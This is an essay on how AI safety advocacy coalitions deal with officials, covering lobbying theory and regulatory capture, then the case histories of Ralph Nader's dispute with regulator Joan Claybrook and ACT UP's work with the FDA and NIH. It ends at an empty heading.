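# How AI safety advocacy coalitions should relate to the officials they lobby

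## The choices a coalition has, and what each side wants from the other

AI safety advocacy is organised work to get governments to put stricter rules on advanced artificial intelligence. Advocates worry that the most capable systems could cause harm on a very large scale, either because someone misuses them or because their makers lose control of them. Their groups usually work in coalitions, in which separate organisations coordinate to win a policy, often for different reasons. No coalition can pass a law or issue a regulation, so each one has to decide how to deal with the officials who can. It can criticise them from a distance, work alongside them, or reward and punish them at elections. Campaigners on consumer protection, AIDS, nuclear weapons and climate all faced the same decision before anyone lobbied about AI.

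### The parties

AI safety groups do quite different kinds of work. Research institutes, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, study the risks and publish their findings. Lobbying groups, such as Encode in the United States and ControlAI in Britain, ask lawmakers for particular measures. Protest groups, such as PauseAI, demonstrate outside company offices and parliaments. Election committees spend money to help or hurt candidates. In the United States, these are often super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

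AI safety groups find allies among trade unions, parents' and child-safety groups, consumer organisations, artists and churches. A parents' group that wants chatbots kept away from children and an institute that worries about engineered pandemics can back the same reporting bill without agreeing on much else. But some critics of the AI companies distrust the safety groups outright. The AI Now Institute complained in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that philanthropic and government interest in extreme risks ended up tying governments more closely to the technology industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies.

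The officials have different jobs too. Legislators vote on bills, and their staff read them. Ministers and their advisers decide what a government will put forward. Agency staff turn broad laws into detailed rules. In the United States, they usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them.

### What passes between them

Officials need information about what a bill would do, whether it would work, and who will object. They also need political cover, meaning something to point to when a colleague or a company asks why they made a decision. Elected officials need votes as well. Advocates need action and access, which is the ability to get an official's time and attention. A group can have plenty of access without any influence over the decision.

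Suppose a group wants AI companies to report serious accidents. It asks to meet a legislator's aide, who gives it half an hour because the legislator sits on the relevant committee. The group leaves a short summary of the problem. The summary is accurate, so the aide calls back with a question and some weeks later sends draft text for comment. After the legislator introduces the bill, the office asks the group to endorse it in public, find a witness for the hearing, and keep quiet about a weak clause. By this point, the official knows that the group would hate to lose their working relationship.

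Nobody can enforce a bargain of this kind. The legislator can take the group's research and vote the other way, and the group can attack the legislator the morning after a meeting. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, treat this as a standing difficulty for theories of lobbying as a trade, because both parties have reason to renege. Some theorists answer that repeated dealing and reputation keep both sides to their word. These work better between people who expect to meet again, which is one reason newcomers get less than established lobbyists.

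The British political scientist Wyn Grant gave the standard description of which pressure groups get access to government. In work published from 1978 onward, he divided them into insider groups, which government regards as legitimate and consults regularly, and outsider groups, which either cannot get that recognition or do not want it. He distinguished insiders that also court the press from those that work quietly, and used the term "prisoner groups" for insiders that depend so heavily on government for money, staff or office space that they cannot easily break away. He divided outsiders into groups that hope to become insiders, groups that lack the skill or standing to do so, and groups that reject the system on principle.

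A group with an insider strategy seeks influence through private, trusted contact with officials, while a group with an outsider strategy uses public pressure, such as press coverage, protests, petitions and advertising. A group chooses its own strategy, but officials decide whether to give it insider status, and they can change their minds after an election.

### Six ways to deal with an official

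**Public opposition.** The coalition campaigns against an official's position from outside, and offers the official only an end to the campaign if the position changes. It gets publicity and complete freedom to say what it thinks. But it can't see what is happening in private, and may learn of a compromise only after the vote. Its harshest members may also make its moderates look better or worse, which scholars of social movements call the radical flank effect.

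Under **independent criticism with contact**, the group publishes unfavourable assessments when it thinks they are true and keeps meeting the officials it assesses. The official gets reliable information and perhaps advance warning of a report, and can point out errors before the text is final. An official who dislikes a report can stop returning calls, but the more likely danger is that the group softens its next report a little, in a way outsiders can't detect, to keep the next meeting.

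With **regular private advice**, the group gives officials discretion as well as expertise. In return, ministers and their advisers show it plans early, while the wording is still easy to change. But the group cannot tell its members what it knows, struggles to prove to donors that it achieved anything, and may find the minister citing its visits as proof of consultation.

In **joint drafting**, the coalition's lawyers write a bill with the staff of a champion, an official who takes up the cause and carries the bill. This gives advocates more direct control over wording than any other arrangement, but it also makes them partly responsible for every concession. If the champion trades away the central clause in the last week, the coalition must either defend a bill it no longer believes in or denounce the champion. Allies who had no part in the drafting may do so first. Opponents will say that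 a special interest wrote the law.

Members of the coalition can take **posts in government** as advisers or agency staff. The coalition gives up some of its best people and gains colleagues who work inside government every day and sometimes have formal authority. But those colleagues owe their loyalty to a new employer and can lose their posts when the government changes. Coalition members who stay outside may also hesitate to criticise an office run by a former colleague.

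**Electoral reward or punishment.** Endorsements, volunteers and money can make an official grateful or nervous. A candidate who wins despite being punished becomes a hostile official who can vote against the coalition. Spending against one party's candidates can make an issue partisan when both parties had been open to it, and it invites the other side to spend more.

A coalition can do several of these at once by dividing the work, and US tax law encourages this. Most American research institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but the charities may devote only a limited part of their work to lobbying and may not support or oppose any candidate. Asking a legislator to back a particular bill counts as lobbying, but publishing balanced research or answering a committee's written request for technical advice normally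 does not. A charity therefore has ample room for independent criticism and some room for private advice.

A "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and may take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors get no tax deduction for their gifts. Many causes therefore run a charity and a sister (c)(4) organisation with separate accounts, and leave most election spending to a super PAC. Officials do not always distinguish between the three, so they may refuse to meet a charity over an advertisement its allies paid for, even if the charity has never commented on a candidate.

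### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying worked by buying votes or changing minds, we would expect lobbyists to focus on undecided legislators instead. Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbyists mainly provide a "legislative subsidy" to lawmakers who share their goals. In their account, this subsidy consists of policy research, political intelligence such as vote counts, and labour such as drafting and speech-writing. It helps legislators do more to achieve their aims without changing those aims.

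The model assumes that influencing a bill takes effort and that legislative offices have scarce time and staff. It also assumes that every office cares about several issues, some more than others, while a lobbyist specialises in one or two.

In a hypothetical example, a staffer has ten hours to divide among three bills. Without the group's help, the staffer spends four hours on an AI safety bill and three each on a housing bill and a veterans' bill. The table shows the total hours of work each bill receives, including the group's.

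| Help from the AI safety group | AI bill | Housing bill | Veterans' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Three hours of finished research, no strings | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| One hour of help for each staff hour on the AI bill; staffer keeps to the old timetable | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Same offer; staffer moves one more hour to the AI bill | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the group does three hours of work that the staffer would otherwise have done, so the office in effect has thirteen hours. If its priorities stay the same, it divides them in the same proportions as before, and the AI bill gains 1.2 hours while the other bills gain 1.8. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant. Because part of it goes to other bills, a lobbyist has reason to favour the keenest allies. An office that spends six hours in ten on AI would put 1.8 of the three extra hours into the AI bill.

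The third and fourth rows show a matching grant, which they think is closer to real life. A lobbyist cannot offer an amendment or call in a favour from a colleague, so the lobbyist's help is useful only if the office also does some work. Matching raises the return on each staff hour spent on AI, and the staffer may respond by moving time to AI from other work, as in the last row. An office that planned to spend no time on AI gets nothing from the offer, because there are no hours to match.

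This theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, particularly committee chairs and others who can get a lot done in an hour, and will seldom approach opponents or the uncommitted. It also predicts that offices will give access to groups with neither money nor voters, provided the work is good and the group shares the office's aim. That is encouraging for AI safety groups, which tend to have more technical expertise than members. Hall and Miler later applied the idea to agencies. Lobbyists also subsidise sympathetic legislators who want to intervene in an agency's work, so a group that cannot get a hearing at the agency may be able to reach it through a legislator.

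The model also implies that a subsidy needs an ally to receive it. If no legislator cares about AI risk, someone must first persuade one or elect one who does. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds, but they think the conditions for it are uncommon. Even when a subsidy helps an ally do more, the extra effort may not produce a law, and researchers who have tried to measure the effects of access and money report mixed results.

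### What capture means

Capture happens when a public body or an advocacy group turns lastingly away from its purpose and towards the interests of those it deals with. The modern idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his famous article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". In that article, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry may want the state to give it money, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

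Stigler's evidence included trucking. In the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler also noticed that politics tends to favour small firms more than a free market would, so regulation does not always suit the biggest company. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners got the largest share relative to their size.

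An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says Stigler's best-known sentence claims too much. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) went further, complaining that scholars and journalists diagnose capture on thin evidence. Their own stricter definition, which Wallach quotes in a review of the book, requires that regulation turn consistently or repeatedly from the public interest towards the interests of the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, someone who alleges capture has to identify the public interest at stake, show a consistent or repeated departure from it, and trace that departure to what the industry did.

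The public interest is hard to identify. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. There may be no such statute for advanced AI yet. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 different goals.

Interest groups can capture officials without bribes or threats. The law professor James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's assumptions because they identify with its people, look up to them, or move in the same circles. Wendy Wagner, also a law professor, described information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

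### Capture in four directions

Agreement between an official and a lobby does not show that either has captured the other. The official may already have held the view, which Hall and Deardorff argue is why lobbyists approach such officials. Both may have read the same evidence, or voters may want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss give a cautionary example. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president by letter to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come round to the railroads' view. Scholars quoted the letter for generations as proof of capture, but it shows only what Olney, an interested party, predicted, not what the commission went on to do.

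**Industry captures officials.** Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, warns that AI safety rules are especially open to capture, and that powerful organisations could use them to enrich themselves unjustly. The Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper attributes this to technical complexity, high stakes, and the concentration of power in a few large firms. An agency that cannot test a model without the developer's help depends on the developer for information about it, and only the largest developers may be able to afford to comply with a costly safety rule. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, concludes from similar worries that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law such as tort and contract.

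Regulatory capture can produce weak rules as easily as strict ones. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared rules that were too lax, or no rules at all, and most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a subtler route, in which companies present their own technical safety measures in ways that help them resist legal oversight. An accusation of capture is therefore of little use unless the accuser says which kind they mean, since a company that wants strict licensing to shut out rivals and a company that wants no law will lobby on opposite sides of the same bill.

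Researchers have begun to measure corporate capture in AI policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reports 249 instances that fit known patterns of capture in 100 news articles, all published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. Fitting a pattern falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test, and one would expect lobbyists to appear in articles about summits and treaty-like negotiations. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal AI dockets. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture,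 but their data do not cover private meetings. Better evidence of capture would be drafts that repeatedly changed in a company's favour after such meetings, against the advice of the agency's own staff.

**Advocates capture officials.** Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers only industry, but Kwak's mechanism isn't limited to industry. Officials can defer to safety researchers because they went to the same universities or admire the same people. Some free-market critics think capture by advocates and capture by industry work together. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old story about alcohol laws. The Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for Sunday closing, and bootleggers profited from it. For the comparison to hold, critics have to identify who profits from the advocates' policies and show that they do. Signs that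 the advocates themselves had captured an office would include repeated appointments from one network, text adopted without outside review, and a policy the office kept after its own evidence had turned against it. If an office can give its own reasons for taking the advocates' advice, they have persuaded it rather than captured it.

**Officials co-opt advocates.** They give critics a role, a title or a share of the credit so that they oppose less. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South, the sociologist Philip Selznick defined co-optation as an organisation's taking new people into its leadership or policy-making to head off threats to its stability or existence. Sometimes the newcomers share responsibility and appear to have power, but have little. At other times the organisation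 gives in to people strong enough to hurt it, and its policy changes. The TVA won over established farming interests in this second way, and they drew it away from some of its original aims. An official who co-opts a critic may therefore end up serving the critic's aims.

A seat on an advisory committee can be a sign of either influence or co-optation. Telling which requires knowing whether the seat came with documents, a vote or any power to delay, and comparing what the group demanded before and after it joined. Fading criticism points to co-optation if the policy stayed the same, but not if the group went quiet because it had won what it asked for.

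**Funders steer advocates.** Advocacy groups depend on grants, and donors who want good relations with a ministry, or who hold shares in an AI company, may want the groups they fund to protect those interests. Wei and colleagues count academics and think tanks among the channels through which companies can reach policymakers indirectly, and experts raised the capture of academics in 10 of their 17 interviews. Here too, agreement between a donor and a group is weak evidence of influence, because donors choose groups whose views they like, just as lobbyists choose legislators. Written conditions on a grant would be direct evidence. Without them, one can look for a group that changed its position soon after changing its main funder, while similar groups with other funders saw the same events and kept theirs.

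## Ralph Nader and the regulator who had worked for him, 1977 to 1981

Ralph Nader was the best-known consumer advocate in the United States in the 1970s. In the 1960s he had documented the car industry's indifference to drivers' safety, and he later founded Public Citizen, whose lawyers lobbied Congress and sued federal agencies. Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, hired many people from the consumer movement. One was Joan Claybrook, an attorney with Public Citizen according to the American Presidency Project's *Nomination of Joan B. Claybrook To Be Administrator*. She had run Public Citizen's lobbying arm, Congress Watch, before taking charge of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars. Time magazine found it hard to believe that a Nader lieutenant had the job, and reported that Carol Foreman, who had once sued the Agriculture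 Department over beef grading and food stamps, now oversaw both programmes.

Within the year, Nader was calling on Claybrook to resign.

### The airbag rule

Nader and the regulator fell out over Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208. The appeals judge J. Skelly Wright set out the standard's history in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979). In 1967 the government required seatbelts in new cars, but few people wore them. By 1969 the Department of Transportation was looking for "passive restraints", which protect occupants without their having to do anything. Two kinds were available, the airbag and a belt that wraps round the occupant as the door closes.

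A 1972 rule would have required passive restraints in all new cars after August 1975, but an appeals court objected to the crash-test dummies. In the rule's interim stage, many new cars would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this interlock so much that Congress banned it in 1974 and gave itself the power to veto any new version of the standard that required more than seatbelts. In 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's transport secretary, accepted that passive restraints worked and were affordable, but he feared another public revolt and proposed only a trial of up to 500,000 cars.

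Carter's transport secretary, Brock Adams, reopened the matter four months later. On 30 June 1977 he made passive restraints compulsory, starting with the largest cars in the 1982 model year, medium-sized cars in 1983 and small cars in 1984. Carmakers could choose which kind to fit. The department estimated that the restraints could prevent about 9,000 deaths and more than 100,000 injuries. Congress let the rule stand.

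In *Politics Delayed Car Safety*, Nader thought three years was more than enough time, which would have meant the summer of 1980, when factories turn to the 1981 models. He also objected that people in small cars, who most needed protection, would wait longest. Adams said that manufacturers needed time to prepare for production and that early voluntary sales would get the public used to the equipment. Nader thought the real reasons were Chrysler's threats to shut down and Adams's fear of a veto in Congress.

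Nader and Public Citizen sued Adams over the delay, while the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, sued to have the rule struck down. Wright's court rejected both challenges in February 1979. It held that the secretary had good cause for the delay, and that Nader's claim about the veto rested on an inference from one event in the record. In *Did Safer Really Have to Be Later for Big Cars?*, Nader replied that his side had found people who had witnessed senior officials admit the veto's influence, but that a judge had refused to let it depose the officials or file the witnesses' statements.

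### The demand for a resignation

Claybrook had also wanted an earlier date. According to Nader, in *Portrait of a Citizen Activist Turned Bureaucrat*, the public docket showed that she had recommended passive restraints in all cars during the 1981 and 1982 model years, and that Adams rejected her recommendation. The difference was at most a year for large cars and two or three years for small ones. Her timetable was close to Nader's, and they disagreed mainly about what she should do after Adams overruled her. She supported his decision in public, and Nader called that support "supine".

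Nader wrote this column seven months into her term, and most of it is about how little she controlled. She could hire or fire only ten of more than 800 employees. The secretary's assistants had stopped her from hiring an investigative lawyer to study the agency's enforcement work and from holding monthly press conferences. Her staff had resisted a plan to test seatbelts in simulated crashes. She had been unable to replace many of the senior officials left over from the Nixon and Ford years. Nader wrote that former advocates in government "must not be allowed to give credibility to bad decisions" and that she would do more good back in the citizens' movement.

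This account is hostile and comes from someone arguing for Claybrook's departure, though the court's history confirms that the decision belonged to Adams. Nader also blamed Adams by name, so he was not attacking a subordinate to spare her boss. He complained that Claybrook's reputation as an advocate made the delay look respectable. The same endorsement from an unknown engineer in her post would have helped Adams much less.

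Others in the movement thought a former advocate in office deserved more latitude. David Cohen of Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, argued that people who entered government had to weigh competing demands and administer the law as written. He thought their old colleagues should not expect them to do whatever they asked, just as the public should not accept industry veterans doing so for industry. Nader objected that this comparison treated the citizens' movement as one more special interest. AI safety groups whose researchers have taken government posts could have the same disagreement.

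Claybrook did not resign. She stayed to use the authority she had, which did not extend to the early timetable. A former NHTSA employee, writing in Legal Reader, recalls that she had him organise a July 1980 report to Congress arguing for automatic crash protection. That year Neil Goldschmidt, who had succeeded Adams, overruled her again by asking congressional negotiators to postpone the 1982 date. After Carter lost the election, she wrote to the heads of the car companies listing the safety problems they could still fix, so that others could hold them to account.

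### What happened to the rule

Nader had predicted in 1977 that the long delay would give carmakers a second chance to kill the standard, and that neither Adams nor Claybrook would be around to defend it when the deadlines came. He was right. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and his transport secretary, Drew Lewis, soon reopened the rule and postponed its start by a year. In October he rescinded it because, as the Justice Department later summarised, he no longer saw a reliable basis for expecting significant safety benefits. The government told the U.S. Supreme Court that when Adams issued the rule, officials had assumed about 60 per cent of cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers were planning to rely mostly on automatic belts, which drivers could detach.

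Insurers, who pay for injuries, challenged the repeal, and Public Citizen filed a brief supporting them. An appeals court ruled unanimously against Lewis in 1982, and in *Small Questions* Nader was delighted that the court called the repeal "lawless action". In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. The Court told the agency to consider the matter further, or else to keep the standard or amend it with proper reasons, but did not itself require airbags.

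These events give some support to both Nader and Claybrook. If Adams had accepted the early end of Claybrook's range, 1981 models with passive restraints would have been on sale before Reagan's inauguration, and repeal would have meant removing equipment already in production. But Congress might have vetoed a faster rule, and Goldschmidt's intervention shows that Carter's own administration could waver. The rule that Nader thought too weak also left a long official record of evidence for passive restraints, and Lewis had to explain why he was departing from it. That record would have helped the insurers whether or not Claybrook had stayed in office.

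### The consumer agency bill

In the same months, Nader was also trying to get Congress to create a consumer protection agency. According to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 747*, the agency could have represented consumers before other federal agencies and in court, collected complaints, and asked agencies for documents. It would have had no power to regulate. Carter and the House leadership backed the bill, but the House defeated it by 227 votes to 189 on 8 February 1978.

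Before the vote, Nader published a column, *What Happened to Them After They Got Elected?*, attacking a group of Democrats he called "mushy liberals", among them Thomas Foley, Patricia Schroeder and Timothy Wirth. He accused them of lacking courage and promised to tell their voters through parades and door-to-door leaflets. He also threatened to campaign in person against members who gave in to business.

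Congress Watch ran a "nickel campaign" in 83 districts, asking voters to send their representative a letter and a five-cent coin, about what the agency would cost each American. Calabrese's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress* reported in September 1977 that nearly 43,000 people had done so. The campaign was milder than advertising against a bill's sponsor, but it still annoyed some members. Samuel Stratton, a New York Democrat who said he was undecided, told reporters that any effect it had on him would tend to make him vote no. A Chamber of Commerce lobbyist said it had made a lot of people mad, though he had an interest in saying so. The organisers claimed that six targeted members had come out for the bill since the campaign began and that at least six more had privately agreed to support it.

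The earlier votes are better evidence than these anecdotes, and they count against the idea that Nader's attacks sank the bill. In 1974 the House passed a similar bill by 293 to 94, according to a White House memo (Needham 1975, *Consumer Protection Legislation*). The next vote, in 1975, was 208 to 199, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Dozens of Republicans who had backed the bill during the Watergate scandal had switched. The majority had fallen from 199 votes to nine before Carter took office and well before Nader turned on the "mushy liberals".

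In May 1977, before the nickel campaign began, the bill got out of committee by one vote, 22 to 21, after Vice President Mondale telephoned Democrats that morning. In September the bill's supporters thought they might be 20 votes short in the House. The following February it got 189 of 416 votes, 20 short of the 209 it needed. If Nader's pressure offended some members that autumn, it either won over about as many others or made little difference. By Nader's own account, Schroeder had dropped her support before he attacked her for doing so.

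Business lobbying explains more of the defeat. The Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Business Roundtable led the opposition, and Calabrese describes congressional offices flooded with letters, calls and visits from influential people, including industrialists from members' own districts. In *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, Nader described a conversation with Charles Bennett, a Florida Democrat who had voted for a stronger bill in 1971, 1974 and 1975. Bennett said he still thought well of the legislation but did not want a primary challenge from the Chamber's allies, and he voted no. Nader had an obvious interest in blaming business money, but Bennett's change of vote fits his account.

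Some members may simply have disliked the idea of another agency. Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, explained his vote against the bill by saying that existing agencies should already be doing this work and that government should be "made better, not bigger" (Office of Congressman Nick Rahall, 1978). Nader had the same complaint about existing agencies, but he saw it as a reason to create a new one.

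### Was it a mistake to attack friends?

*Public Citizens* (2021), by the historian Paul Sabin, traces how this could happen on a larger scale, an argument he also explained to the journalist James Surowiecki in the interview *Who Killed Big Government?* (2021). From the 1960s, liberal critics showed that agencies often served the industries they were supposed to regulate. Their movement helped to pass strict environmental and safety laws. Because it distrusted the agencies, those laws gave them tough mandates and little discretion, and the movement expected to watch over the results itself.

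Carter then tried to keep the new protections while making regulation cheaper and more flexible, an effort Sabin (2015) examines in *Everything has a price*. Conservatives attacked Carter for it, and so did the advocates, who accused his economists of trading lives for dollars. In Sabin's view, the movement needed an active government but was devoted to criticising it, and never worked out how to make a positive case for government at the same time. Reagan told voters more simply that government was the problem.

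How much this criticism mattered is disputable. Tomás Rangil's French review, *Des mobilisations à la dérégulation* (2022), summarises Sabin's book as showing that citizens' campaigns prepared the ground for conservatism and led to deregulation. But Carter lost in 1980 amid high inflation and the hostage crisis in Iran, and nothing in the airbag dispute shows that Nader's columns swayed many voters. Rahall's statement fits Sabin's argument better, because a member of Congress who has heard for years that agencies fail has a ready reason to vote against a new one.

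Nader argued that politicians discount support they can't lose. He complained that Adams had given more weight to an unlikely revolt in Congress than to the certain backing of insurers, car workers and consumer groups. If a secretary expects advocates to applaud whatever he decides, he can make concessions to Chrysler instead. Nader applied the same reasoning to elections. Wavering Democrats told supporters to accept them because the alternative was worse, and he reported that consumer groups were increasingly willing to risk the alternative.

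I think Nader was right about the bargaining, because an advocate who will never criticise a friendly official has no leverage over them. But I think he took the risk too lightly. Sabin points out that attacking Democrats felt safe in the 1970s because they held huge majorities in Congress and seemed certain to keep them. When control of a government depends on a few seats, the same attack could do the advocates far more harm.

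The advocate's choice of demand also matters. Nader could have condemned the timetable, sued over it and published Claybrook's overruled recommendation without telling her to leave. Her resignation would have embarrassed Adams briefly, but it would also have removed an official who wanted almost the same dates as Nader. Nader seems to have made such demands routinely. The Spokesman-Review's *Nader* reports that in 1996, while running for president, he called for three of President Clinton's transport officials to resign.

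The case shows that a movement can stay independent of an official from its own ranks, even one who had recently worked for its leader. But it isn't evidence that independence got better results than loyalty would have, because Nader's attacks changed neither the deadlines nor Claybrook's mind, and we can't know what would have happened if he had been quieter. The quarrel did no lasting damage to their relationship. After leaving government, Claybrook became president of Public Citizen and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who'll be your activist, citizen?* (2008), ran it for 27 years.

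## AIDS activists who protested at the agencies and then sat on their committees

Nader thought an advocate with little power inside government did more good outside it. A decade later, AIDS activists in New York tried to work inside and outside government at once. Their group, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), began in March 1987 with street protests against drug companies, politicians and health agencies. Within four years, some of its members had seats on the committees that planned the government's AIDS drug trials, and other members wanted them to stop meeting officials.

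The fullest account is the sociologist Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996), which draws on interviews with activists, researchers and officials. Epstein admits that he sympathizes strongly with the activists, but he also quotes at length their opponents and their critics within the movement.

### The protest at the FDA

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. In 1988 the only HIV drug it had approved was AZT, which could cost $800 a month and which many patients could not tolerate. A new drug first went through Phase I, a small safety trial, and then larger trials to test whether it worked. Many people with AIDS did not expect to live until those trials ended.

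In July 1988 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, let patients import small amounts of unapproved drugs for their own use. ACT UP thought this was far too little. On 11 October more than a thousand demonstrators gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, some carrying mock tombstones. They chanted "We're the experts, let us in!", according to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*. Police arrested about 200 of them.

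Before the demonstration, ACT UP members including Jim Eigo and Mark Harrington had written a 35-page handbook on how drug approval worked, and the group's media committee had condensed it into a few demands. ACT UP wanted patients to be able to get drugs that had passed Phase I, and insurers to pay for experimental treatment. It also wanted researchers to stop giving placebos to dying people and to admit women, people of colour and drug users to trials.

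Two weeks later a much smaller group met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP, told Epstein that the scene outside had been theatre. Before the meeting, the activists picked about five issues from a list of some forty and agreed on their priorities.

Conservatives were also pressing the FDA to loosen drug regulation, including the Heritage Foundation, the Wall Street Journal's editorial page and officials in Reagan's White House. The activists sometimes worked with them, which put the activists at odds with consumer protection groups. Meanwhile, patients' "buyers clubs" were importing so many unapproved drugs that the FDA could not easily stop them.

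### Learning how trials worked

Few of the activists had scientific training. Harrington had studied German critical theory and was writing film scripts when he joined. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, who had worked for twenty years as a pharmaceutical chemist, taught the new recruits. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein read a foot-high stack of papers on one drug about ten times before it made sense to her.

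Once the activists could discuss the science, researchers felt bound by their professional norms to answer them. Epstein calls such activists "lay experts". They had learned the researchers' language, but they also knew things that researchers did not, such as which trials patients would join and why participants broke the rules.

Their proposal for a "parallel track" relied on this second kind of knowledge. Patients could usually get an experimental drug only by enrolling in a trial of it. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral drug division, argued that wider access would slow or halt trials because patients would have less reason to enrol. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a treatment information group in San Francisco, replied that restricting access was already ruining the trials. Patients lied or paid bribes to get in, secretly took other medicines, and shared pills so that nobody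 got only the placebo. Many dropped out when they learned they were on placebo. If desperate patients could get the drug elsewhere, Delaney argued, those who still enrolled would be more likely to follow the rules.

Eigo and other New York activists turned this argument into a plan, and ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) devoted a section to it. Once a drug had passed Phase I, researchers would test it in an ordinary controlled trial, while patients who did not meet the trial's entry rules or lived too far away to join would get it free.

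ACT UP took the document to the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989. That month Anthony Fauci, who headed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and the government's AIDS research, told the New York Times that he supported the parallel track, which did not require a new law. The drug company Bristol-Myers then asked ACT UP members to help write the rules for distributing its drug ddI, according to Treatment Action Group's *Storming Montréal’s Palais de Congrès, and Makeshift Battle Stations*. Fauci later said that wider access had not hampered the trials, which still enrolled enough patients and finished. He had staked his reputation on that result, but Epstein reports nothing that contradicts him.

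The activists also found allies among the government's statisticians. Peter Staley of ACT UP remembered in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that the Montreal report "wowed" researchers. But Susan Ellenberg, NIAID's chief statistician for AIDS trials, mostly wrote notes in its margins expressing dismay at what the activists had misunderstood, though in places she wondered why NIAID wasn't already doing what they asked. She invited them to join her working group on trial methods.

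They soon agreed about entry rules. The doctors who ran trials wanted patients to be as alike as possible so that the data would be clean. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for a ddI trial and found only three who qualified. The statistician David Byar said this strictness was usually hard to justify. If researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, they could include people taking other medicines and still compare the treatments fairly. They should also include people with abnormal test results, because doctors would later prescribe the drug to such people.

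The activists changed their minds too. Eigo had once seen no need for placebos, but by 1991 he accepted them in short trials that could answer an important question.

### How they got the seats

NIAID funded the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a national network of researchers whose committees chose which trials to run. Harrington complained that its leading members met in private and favoured large studies of the antiviral drugs they worked on. Treatments for the infections that AIDS patients caught got much less money.

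Fauci was willing to let activists into these meetings, but many researchers were not. In 1989, according to Bruce Nussbaum's account, which Epstein cites, Fauci told Daniel Hoth, who ran the programme, to get the researchers used to the idea. One of them asked how they could hold a serious discussion beside someone who believed in a worthless drug. After activists gatecrashed a meeting late that year, officials offered them an advisory body, the Community Constituency Group, but no seats on the key committees, and the activists refused.

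On 21 May 1990 a thousand demonstrators gathered at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent agency, in Bethesda, Maryland. They occupied Hoth's office, and police arrested 82 people. Harrington recalled that Staley had proposed a dinner with Fauci beforehand to warn him about the protest and assure him that they could still discuss their differences. Fauci later opened all the network's meetings and gave each of the 22 members of the Community Constituency Group a regular seat on one of the network's committees, including the executive committee. In return, he wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric.

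Fauci said he let the activists in because he had come to think much of their criticism was valid and because he wanted to know how patients would receive his programmes. Since he had favoured the idea before the NIH protest, the protest probably did more to overcome his researchers' resistance than to change his own mind. This resembles the help Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists give officials who already agree with them, except that ACT UP helped Fauci by putting pressure on his colleagues. It is hard to tell from interviews whether the protests also made the negotiators look more moderate, as the radical flank effect would suggest.

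The activists had turned down a purely advisory role, and the seats they accepted let them into discussions that the network had kept closed. That makes the arrangement look less like co-optation, even though they were asked to quieten down in return. Some of the changes they had asked for followed. White patients fell from 82 per cent of new recruits to the network's trials in 1988 to 56 per cent in 1994, while the ratio of men to women fell from about thirteen to one to about five to one. Epstein doesn't give the activists all the credit, but he thinks they made the change politically necessary.

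### The moratorium and the split

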